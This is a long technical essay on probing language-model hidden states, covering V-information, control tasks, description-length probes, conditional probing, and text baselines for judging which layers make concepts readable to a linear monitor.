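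At layer 2, y = q XOR z. Since q and z are again independent fair coin flips, the argument for layer 0 applies unchanged.

| Layer | Contents | Mutual information | Linear V-information | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁, x₂, z | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| 1 | u, v, z | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 2 | q, z | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |

At layer 0, a probe can be right three times out of four even though the V-information is zero. For example, a probe with the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 has a loss of 0.45 bits on each of the three inputs it classifies correctly, but 4.4 bits on (1,1), where it is confidently wrong. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the one bit it would get by ignoring the input. Smaller weights bring the average down towards one bit but never below it. A probe trained on cross-entropy with perfectly balanced data therefore ends up with zero weights and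 guesses, so it never finds the 75% solution.

The 75% probe's decisions do contain information. An output of 0 is always correct, and an output of 1 is correct two times out of three. A second function that replaced each output with these frequencies would obtain 0.31 bits. But V does not include this combination, because a threshold followed by a table of probabilities is not a linear probe. For a monitor that only compares a score with a threshold, accuracy may well be the more relevant of the two measures.

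The rise and fall in the table are for a linear probe. A reader that can also multiply pairs of entries obtains the full bit at layer 0, since y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and it also obtains the full bit at the other two layers.

### When a layer cannot help

The data processing inequality holds again if the reader can perform the layer's computation itself. Let t be the step from layer l to the next, so that Zₗ₊₁ = t(Zₗ). If, for every function f the reader may apply to Zₗ₊₁, it may also apply f∘t (first t, then f) to Zₗ, then the step cannot raise V-information.

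The proof takes one line. The functions of the form f∘t are among those available at layer l, and the lowest loss over all available functions is no higher than the lowest over some of them:

H_V(Y|Zₗ) ≤ inf E[−log₂ f[t(Zₗ)](Y)] = H_V(Y|Zₗ₊₁)

The entropy without input is the same at both layers, so subtracting each layer's conditional entropy from it gives I_V(Zₗ₊₁→Y) ≤ I_V(Zₗ→Y). A reader without limits always meets the condition. The result does not depend on using cross-entropy as the loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves the same inequality for any loss with a finite set of possible decisions, provided the decision rule is unrestricted, so the best achievable accuracy, for instance, cannot rise from one layer to the next.

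A linear reader meets the condition for any affine step, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. If t(z) = Az + c, then

σ(w·(Az + c) + b) = σ((Aᵀw)·z + (w·c + b))

and the right-hand side is another linear probe. Rotating, stretching or mixing the entries of a hidden state therefore cannot help a linear reader that may use any weights. If the matrix is invertible, the argument also runs backwards and the V-information stays the same. Any rise in the linear V-information of a whole transformer layer must come from its nonlinear parts, which are the activation function in the MLP, the content-dependent weights in attention, and the rescaling step. If the monitor reads only one position, a rise can also come from content that attention brought in from elsewhere.

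If the information a reader can use rises from one layer to the next, the later layer has computed something the reader could not compute itself. Usable information would never rise for a reader that could run the rest of the network before applying a linear probe. It can still rise for a small MLP probe, because running a layer and then the MLP may take more computation than an MLP of that size can do. The converse does not hold, since a layer may compute something the reader cannot and still not help it predict the label.

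Finzi, Qiu and colleagues remark that Xu and colleagues never explicitly prove that V-information can violate the inequality. The XOR example proves the violation for linear readers without assuming, as the decryption example does, that nobody can break the cipher quickly.

The result for affine steps can fail when large weights are penalized. Suppose a hidden state is a single number, 0.1 for harmful prompts and −0.1 for harmless ones, and the reader's weight cannot exceed 1. The reader obtains only 0.07 bits about a balanced label. If the next layer multiplies the number by 100, the same reader obtains more than 0.999 bits. This step is affine, but the reader cannot reproduce it because that would require a weight of 100.

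Hidden state vectors get longer with depth, so a penalised probe could do better at later layers for this reason alone. Rescaling every entry to the same variance only partly fixes this, because a probe still needs large weights to read a concept that depends on a small difference between two entries that otherwise vary together.

A probe with ten times as many weights as training prompts is difficult to train without penalties. Xu and colleagues limit the size of the weights when they derive their sampling bound for linear readers, and *When Does Text Inform?* uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows how much such restrictions can matter. It compares 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers by reconstructing one layer from the other. For every pair, free affine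 maps reconstructed best, rotations with a single scaling factor came next, and pure rotations did worst. Two layers may therefore differ greatly for a reader limited to rotations but be almost the same for one with free weights.

### The strongest probe or the simplest

V-information depends on V, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose it. Researchers who study the grammatical knowledge of language models were already arguing about this choice.

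Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued for simple probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a vector preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy may be due to what the probe learned in training. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

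Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from just before transformers became standard, which has one layer of word vectors and two layers that take in context. On the first context layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's extra tenth of a point on real tags may come from its greater flexibility. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

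Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. With a linear probe, the first context layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is, and that there is no difference between learning the task and finding the structure in the vectors. They also objected to the control task, because its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though a good part of knowing a language is memorising words.

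Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often mistook words ending in -s for plural names, and saw this as a possible sign that less selective probes misrepresent what the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so by this standard simple probes mislead more. They conceded that simple probes may show how accessible information is, but did not think the number of layers in a probe measures accessibility, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough.

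Hewitt and Ethayarajh's group concluded from the data processing inequality only that probing must have a goal other than estimating mutual information. They compare a language model to someone who decrypts a document, which is useful work for the next reader. In their account, the family V is a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and the researcher needs a reason from outside the theory to choose it. A linear V tests whether the property lies along a direction. They deliberately leave open which family is correct.

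The two sides' methods differ less than their arguments do. Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues compare the original vectors with a control version. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) uses a proof and experiments to argue that these controls are equivalent for choosing a probe, as long as both are random.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the worst in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. If success on random tags came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn them from any vectors. Hewitt and Liang's finding about word identity also suggests that part of the success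 comes from the vectors. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to look for another explanation of a high score, but it does not prove that the score is spurious.

Control tasks remain in use and have become more specific. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of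 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Much of this dispute is settled for a monitor, because the operator has already decided what the monitor may compute. The relevant quantity is V-information for that set of functions. A stronger probe matters when someone wants to claim that a concept is absent, since a linear probe's failure at layer 0 of the XOR network does not support that claim. Flexible probes are still risky in practice, because one that memorises particular words may do well on held-out prompts from the same collection and badly on other traffic. V-information is an average over one distribution of prompts, so its value for one distribution does not carry over to another.

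### Counting the effort of finding the probe

V-information depends only on the best function in V, not on how much data it takes to find that function. With a few hundred labelled prompts, the amount of data needed can matter as much as the final loss.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so the total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

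In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe itself. She sends a small first block uncompressed, which takes one bit per label if there are two equally likely labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on this block. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The number of bits needed for each compressed block is the cross-entropy, on that block, of the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

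Suppose there are 800 labels and the probe at either of two layers reaches a loss of 0.1 bits per label once it has trained on 400. At one layer the loss is already 0.2 after 100 labels and 0.1 after 200. At the other it is 0.9 and 0.5. Alice sends blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400 labels:

Easy layer: 100 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 180 bits

Hard layer: 100 + 90 + 100 + 40 = 330 bits

The final losses would give the two layers the same V-information, but the hard layer needs nearly twice as many bits.

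In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights directly, but only as precisely as the task requires. The total length is the number of bits used for the weights plus the remaining loss on the labels. The two codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments. On ELMo's word-vector layer, their MLP probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. But the higher accuracy required a much more complicated probe, so the random tags needed 267,000 bits in the variational code and the real ones 163,000.

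Codelength also ranked layers more consistently than accuracy did. ELMo's first context layer had the higher accuracy with one random seed and the second did with another, but the first layer had the shorter codelength every time. Voita and Titov also found the results stable across ten probe designs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes. However, Hewitt and colleagues point out that this method also requires choosing a family of probes. Codelength also increases with large weights or slow learning, so an affine transformation of the representation can change it, much as it can change a norm penalty.

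Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) make the amount of data part of the definition of information in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples, and predicts new labels with and without the hidden state. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the cross-entropies of these two sets of predictions. It corresponds to one point on a learning curve, while the online code adds up the losses along the curve.

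Bayesian mutual information can be negative. For example, an agent might expect two independent fair coin flips to match with probability 2/3. Before seeing the first flip, the agent gives each outcome of the second a probability of ½, so its log loss is one bit. After seeing the first flip, its loss is 0.58 bits when the flips match and 1.58 when they differ, which averages 1.08. Seeing the first flip therefore makes its predictions worse by about 0.08 bits. Similarly, in Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, BERT's long vectors led agents to overfit when they had very little data.

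As the amount of data N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information for the agent's set of functions, under some technical conditions. If that set contains the true relationship, Bayesian mutual information approaches mutual information. Pimentel had argued for using the strongest possible probe, but a year later he and Cotterell wrote that probing is not fully sensible with unlimited data, because nobody would then need pretrained vectors.

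A more recent theory limits computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps. They select the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

For the selected program, the first part is the epiplexity of the data, the structure an observer with this time limit can learn. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, what still looks random to that observer. In the version for labels, the program predicts Y from X. This resembles Voita and Titov's variational code, but it uses the length of a program instead of the code length of the weights, and it has an explicit time limit.

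The time limit changes which data count as random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of k bits into a longer one of n bits. An observer without limits sees only k bits of entropy in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, an observer limited to polynomial time sees nearly n bits of entropy and almost no structure. So a deterministic computation has created information for this observer. Here it made the data less predictable, whereas a useful layer makes the label more predictable.

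To show that computation can also create structure, they trained language models to predict the result of running simple cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, for 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, and both quantities were small. On rule 30 the models made no progress, so the result looked random throughout. Rule 54 produced both randomness and structure, and the models kept improving with longer training.

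Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time needed to run a function but not the time needed to find it. In the RSA example with a fixed pair of keys, a function with the private key built in decrypts quickly. If V contained every fast function, it would contain this one, and the encrypted messages would have high V-information even though nobody could find the function by training. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing V to be a set of language-processing functions. The formal definition of epiplexity also limits only the program's running time. Since a key is short, the definition would not exclude the function either, given enough data. But when Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in practice, their compute limit covers training as well as prediction.

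The theory has a counterpart to the closure result. If an observer gets enough extra time to run an invertible step f, its description of the data before the step is longer than its description of the data after the step by at most the length of f plus a constant. Receiving the processed data therefore helps the observer only by saving that time and program length.

### Readers built like the network

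One can also choose V to match what the network itself can compute. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the hidden states. V-information then measures how much that component could extract. The component that reads the last layer of a classifier is linear, so the probe should be linear too, like those of Alain and Bengio.

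They applied the principle to attention heads, each of which is one copy of the attention computation. Their probe used query and key matrices like a head's, trained from scratch so that the attention weights would reproduce the grammatical links between words. Using a large neural network, they estimated the total information about an English sentence's syntax tree at 31.2 bits. The probe obtained 28.0 bits at layer 7 of BERT, about 90% of that total. When they forced the query and key matrices to be equal, as in some earlier probes, the best result dropped to 23 bits, so a slightly too narrow probe would have understated what the heads could use by about five bits.

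None of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled the syntax trees, though several heads might share the work. The 28 bits are an upper limit on what one such head could extract, and they don't show how much BERT uses. Similarly, high V-information for a linear probe means that a monitor with that probe can read the concept, even if no later part of the network does.

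## Measuring readability layer by layer

The shape of a layerwise accuracy curve depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. Some of these choices change which layer has the highest accuracy, and the choice of token position alone can produce most of the rise in accuracy across layers.

### Label, position and pooling

Linear probes can give quite different results when the same fact is labelled in two ways. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained linear probes on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, to identify what is on each square. Accuracy was about 74% with the labels black, white and empty, and 99% with the labels mine, theirs and empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but the rule is an XOR, which a linear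 probe cannot compute.

If the label is a behaviour, the researcher has to run the model to get it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate premise, like writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. According to a panel of five other models, it asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of them. The probe had to predict this from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The answers came from a hosted copy of the model and the hidden states from the published weights, and the two could have behaved differently. When Jalal-Kamali reran 50 of the prompts on the published weights, 48 of the answers got the same label.

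The choice of position matters most in the early layers. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B using pairs of short texts written by a language model. The texts in each pair had the same sentence structure, but only one expressed a concept such as ambition. At the last token, probe accuracy for ambition was close to 50% before any layer had run, 81% after the first layer and 92% after the last. When the vectors were averaged over all tokens instead, accuracy was already 87% before the first layer.

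With eᵢ for the table vector of the i-th token, the score of such a probe is

w·(e₁ + … + e_N)/N + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_N)/N + b

The probe gives every token a fixed score and takes the mean. It ignores word order and context, so the 87% comes from vocabulary alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues had tried to keep such cues out of the texts, but it is hard to write about ambition without words like "aim" and "reach", both of which appear in the ambitious half of their sample pair. Much of the rise in the last-token curve therefore probably comes from attention moving information about these words to the last position.

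Averaging works less well on long texts. The same researchers generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with ambition appearing in only two sentences per story. The last-token probe's output, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and then fell. The pattern disappeared with a running average over all tokens so far, because a few ambitious words hardly change the mean of several hundred.

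Papers also number layers differently. In some, layer 0 is the vectors from the embedding table. Jalal-Kamali's layer 0 must be the output of the first layer, because the probe scores above chance there. The last token of a chat prompt is normally a fixed marker, so its embedding would be the same for every prompt and a probe couldn't use it to tell prompts apart. The "layer 28" in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is the state after the model's final rescaling step, so it isn't quite comparable with the 27 layers before it.

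### Standardising, and the size of the reader

The researcher next standardises the states separately for each layer, subtracting each entry's mean over the training prompts and then dividing by its standard deviation. This removes part of the advantage that a penalised probe gets from longer vectors.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* then compresses each standardised state from 2,048 numbers to 16 by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. It computes the means, standard deviations and directions from the training prompts alone, so that nothing about the test prompts leaks into the probe. Compression makes overfitting less likely, but it also gives the probe less information and may discard a concept that accounts for little of the variation.

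Abdelwahab and colleagues varied the number of components for ambition at the last token:

| Probe weights | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 74% | 73% |
| 40 | 75% | 78% | 84% |
| 80 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| 4,096 (no compression) | 81% | 91% | 92% |

Layer 1 scores slightly higher than layer 15 when the probe has 80 weights, but ten points lower when it has all 4,096. Someone who used only the smaller probe might conclude that the first half of the network does nothing to make this concept easier to read.

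On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, probe accuracy at layer 1 fell from 74% with 80 weights to 69% with all 896. A probe with all 896 weights can represent any probe with 80, so the drop must come from training. Either the search stopped short of the best weights or the probe overfitted. A plot of accuracy by layer using such probes would reflect both differences between layers and differences in how well each probe was trained.

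### Held-out accuracy and bits

Jalal-Kamali had 8,192 weights to fit and only 100 prompts, so he used cross-validation. He split the prompts into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. He chose the size of the penalty on the weights with a second cross-validation inside the training parts, so the test prompts influenced neither the weights nor the penalty. He scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 0.5 for a probe that always predicts the larger class.

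If a dataset contains variations on the same few prompts, a random split puts similar prompts in both the training and test sets. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how a code model represents elements of the Python language, using prompts generated from a few patterns per element. Wilam kept all prompts from the same pattern in the same set so that a probe couldn't score well just by recognising the pattern.

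A permutation test checks whether a held-out score could be luck. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times for each layer. If k of the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (200 + 1)

Every tested layer from layer 4 onwards passed the shuffle test. From layer 16 onwards, no shuffled run matched the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow. Layer 0 did not pass. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63, but with 100 prompts, even a score 13 points above chance may be due to luck.

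Accuracy also hides differences that cross-entropy shows. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes for parts of speech on every layer of RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer similar to BERT. From layer 4 to layer 12, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.9%, while held-out cross-entropy rose by more than a third, from 0.117 to 0.161 bits per word. Most words are easy, and the probe still got them right at layer 12, but with less confidence. This matters for a monitor with an adjustable threshold, because confidence determines how many harmless prompts score above the threshold.

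### Uncertainty about the best layer

In Jalal-Kamali's curve, balanced accuracy rises to 0.74 at layer 20, then stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. The standard error of an accuracy a on n prompts is roughly

√(a(1 − a)/n) = √(0.866 × 0.134 / 100) ≈ 0.034

so the whole plateau is about one standard error high. The data show that the second half of the network is better than the early layers, but not which layer in the second half is best.

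*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* reports each peak with a range of layers, those whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the best, as measured across the five test parts. For one label, whether the model answers an obscure question correctly, the range covers almost the entire network, so the peak layer is not worth mentioning. The range is a little crude because all layers are tested on the same prompts, and their errors tend to rise and fall together. A bootstrap handles this better. It resamples the test prompts with replacement, recomputes the whole curve, and records the best layer. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times gives the share of resamples in which each layer is best.

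The height of the peak is also biased upwards, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If the eleven tested layers on Jalal-Kamali's plateau were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be 1.6 standard errors, or about five points, above the true value. The actual bias is smaller because the errors are correlated. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that see only the question, and warns that margins of about one point also appear with shuffled labels. Garg avoids the problem in the Othello experiment by choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it once on another.

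### When every layer scores near 100%

When a label is easy to predict, linear probes score about the same at every layer. Wilam trained such probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model with 24 layers, to distinguish a Python element from the same word in another role, for example the "for" of a loop from a "for" in a comment. The median accuracy over 164 elements was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint and 0.999 at the end of training. Wilam concluded that such scores cannot be used to rank layers, elements or stages of training. Switching to the AUC did not help, and neither did a harder contrast between two grammatical roles of the same word.

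Measuring readability in bits would not help much either. If a linear probe separates the classes perfectly at every layer, larger weights push its cross-entropy towards zero, and every layer's score approaches the full entropy of the label. The number of examples a probe needs to reach that point may still differ between layers, and Voita and Titov's codelength measures this difference. A researcher can also look for harder negative examples, such as harmless prompts with alarming words.

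The best layer is also hard to identify with other measures of where a concept sits. Wilam measured, without a probe, how strongly individual neurons in each layer respond to a Python element. Leaving out the last layer changed which layer had the largest response for 41% of the elements. If that layer is simply the one with the highest value, the last layer must have had the largest response in all those cases, so where the concept peaks for these elements depends on whether one counts the last layer.

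### Control tasks

None of the checks so far shows whether a probe reads something the model has computed or something already obvious from the input words. Control tasks, such as Hewitt and Liang's random word tags, partly address this problem. The control has to be run at every layer because word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others.

Many later controls are weaker than this one. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels, or replaced the input tokens with random ones, and tested the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model, and they concluded that the probes do not learn the concepts on their own. But a probe trained on shuffled labels can learn no rule that carries over to correctly labelled texts, so it should score 50% however flexible it is. In Hewitt and Liang's task, by contrast, each word keeps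 its tag, so a probe that memorises words will do well on new sentences. Shuffling also cannot reveal the vocabulary effect in the ambition data, because it breaks the link between words and labels. It mainly detects mistakes in the procedure, such as test prompts that leak into the training set.

When a label applies to a whole prompt, a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would be to assign a random label to each topic or each source of prompts. A probe that predicted these labels well would be recognising the topic or source. Wilam instead removes the effect of the word itself by using data in which "for" appears in both the positive and the negative examples.

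### Conditional probing

Control tasks help judge a probe. Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word vectors from the embedding table.

The usual method is to train one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, then subtract the baseline probe's accuracy from the layer probe's. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example where this goes wrong. A sentence contains the word "record" twice, once as a noun and once as a verb. The baseline probe is given only the word, so it has to tag both the same way and gets 75% of the words right. The layer's representation contains the part of speech only for words used in an unusual role and is zero for all others, so a probe on it gets 25% right. The difference is −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

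Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the second probe both inputs, joined into one long vector:

gain of layer l = Perf([B; Zₗ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the held-out performance and Zₗ the hidden state. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. In the example the joint probe gets everything right, and the gain is +25 points. If performance is the negative cross-entropy, the gain estimates the conditional version of V-information:

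I_V(Zₗ→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Zₗ)

They used this to settle a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open about ELMo. In a plain comparison with the word vectors, the first context layer scored 0.20 bits for parts of speech and the second scored 0.16. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead had come from information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

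In RoBERTa the effect is larger. The gains below follow from the cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for parts of speech:

| Layer | Accuracy of the layer alone | Gain over word vectors, separate probes | Gain over word vectors, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 0.191 bits | 0.194 bits |
| 4 | 97.6% | 0.219 bits | 0.226 bits |
| 8 | 97.4% | 0.207 bits | 0.227 bits |
| 11 | 97.1% | 0.182 bits | 0.224 bits |
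| 12 | 96.9% | 0.175 bits | 0.219 bits |

The separate probes show that a fifth of the gain at layer 4 is gone by the last layer, while the conditional probes show that only 3% is. The later layers make the word's usual part of speech harder to read, but they keep what the context added. Conditioning also moves the best layer from 4 to 8, though this means little because the conditional curve is nearly flat from layer 3 to layer 10. Conditioning somewhat reduced the differences between layers for the grammatical relations between words, and it did not change the trend for names and sentiment.

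Conditional probing measures what a reader can recover from the baseline and the layer together. A monitor that reads only layer 12 gets the accuracy of a probe on that layer alone, which can be much lower, even if layer 12 adds a lot to the word vectors. For example, suppose a layer's state contains the sum of the label and some noise, and the baseline contains the noise. A linear reader with both inputs can subtract the noise and recover the label, while a reader with either input alone does much worse. An operator who wants to use a conditional probing result should therefore give the monitor both inputs.

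### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg adds an upper reference point. Let T be the quantity the probe should predict, I the full input to the model, and O some restricted description of the input, such as its vocabulary. For a numerical T, the best R² that anyone can reach from each of them is

floor: ρ²_O = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling: ρ²_I = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T)

The difference is the headroom. A probe with score R²_H on the hidden states recovers the share

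U_H = (R²_H − ρ²_O) / (ρ²_I − ρ²_O)

No probe on the hidden states can exceed the ceiling, for the same reason that no layer can add information about the prompt. A bad probe can fall below the floor. With yes-or-no labels, accuracy replaces R².

Take the claim by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that the Llama-2 models represent where places are. Their linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model predicts the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91. Garg trained classifiers and regressors on nothing but the spelling of the names, in pieces of two to four letters, and reached 0.61. With the ceiling set to 1,

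U_H = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77

For places in New York City, the probe scores 0.36 and a baseline using only the names' spelling scores 0.33, so the share is 0.03/0.67, or 0.04. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, and the probe gives hardly any evidence of a map of the city beyond what the names reveal.

Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for language models, because locating a city from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data does not supply. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes U_H too low. The floor is also an estimate, and a better text classifier would raise it, so the reported U_H may be too high. In principle the spelling determines the name, so the floor measures only what a classifier can learn from the text with the probe's training examples, not all the information in the text. This is the relevant comparison for a monitor,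 because its operator could train a text classifier on the same examples with little compute.

Garg applied the method to four groups of published probes. The shares come from unrounded scores:

| Target | Floor from the text or moves | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places, New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
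| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Truth, number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth, cities to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The probes for user attributes come from Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained them on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A text classifier that counts single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters reaches an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and all four published probe scores lie within the text classifier's margin of error. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute shows in the wording by design. Some of the cues are also specific to the model that wrote the conversations.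 When the text classifier is trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy drops to between 0.76 and 0.90. Llama-2-Chat may still have a representation of its user, but these scores cannot show that it does. The shares in the table mean little here, because with a headroom of 0.02, a one-point difference in accuracy changes the share by half.

The truth probes by Marks and Tegmark (2023) do much better, at least when they transfer. Within a single dataset, wording can be enough, and the text classifier reaches 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another. When both are trained on number comparisons and tested on whether a Spanish word has been translated correctly, the classifier is at chance while the probe scores 0.97. Two other transfers went badly. From "larger than" to "smaller than", the classifier got every statement wrong because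 the wording cues were reversed, and the probe scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion one. From cities to negated sentences about cities, the probes scored 0.75 and 0.37. When the floor is well below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of computing a share.

How much information the floor includes is a judgement call. In Othello, a floor that uses only the move number and the square is 0.62, and one that also uses which player placed a disc there is 0.80. A nonlinear probe for the disc colours recovers 72% of the headroom above the lower floor and 45% of the headroom above the higher one. Garg recommends reporting several floors that use increasing amounts of information, and choosing them before looking at the probe.

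The headroom can shrink from either end. If alarming words alone identify nearly every harmful prompt in a dataset, the floor rises towards the ceiling. If the label is a behaviour that depends on randomly sampled tokens, the ceiling falls. Suppose half of the prompts lead to a refusal 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The best possible predictor that sees only the prompt would then be right about single outcomes 70% of the time. With a floor of 50%, a probe with only 66% accuracy recovers 0.16/0.20, or 80%, of the headroom.

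A score can also fall because the ceiling fell. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a hidden quantity, the amount by which the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, and the gain from conditional probing fell equally far. The exact ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because the new data contained less information about this quantity. With a floor of zero, the share barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85, although the other two measures alone would suggest that the hidden states got worse. The models' predictions did get worse, with errors more than twice those of an estimator that knows the hidden quantity, so a constant share does not mean that a model copes well with the change in data.

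The floor and ceiling are the same for every layer, so normalising a layerwise curve stretches and shifts it without changing the order of the layers, whereas conditional probing can change that order. The floor affects how much of the curve's height counts as evidence about the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* marks the floor on three curves for Qwen3-1.7B. The probe reaches 98.2% at detecting whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends, but text features such as the year reach 95.2%. The best layer beats text features by 7.4 points at predicting whether a failed answer will be a refusal or a wrong statement. It beats them by only 2.4 points at predicting whether the answer will be correct, which is within the variation between test parts.

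### A small model as the floor

Counting words is a weak baseline for a label that depends on what a request means, so Jalal-Kamali also trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B. This small model had never produced the answers in question, so any information in its states about the 70-billion-parameter model's clarifying questions must come from the prompts. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with a peak of 0.866 on the large model. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the large model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and that any competent model represents ambiguity.

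The large model's probe scores 0.866, compared with 0.72 for the small model's. This margin of 0.146 is about half of the 0.28 between the small model's score and the maximum of 1. It is roughly two and a half standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent. The margin is somewhat overstated, because 0.866 is the best score from 20 layers, while 0.72 is the score at the deepest layer tested in the small model. Jalal-Kamali also concedes that part of the margin may come from the larger model processing the same prompt in more detail. A model of similar size that responds differently to these requests would be a stricter control, since it should process the prompts in about as much detail.

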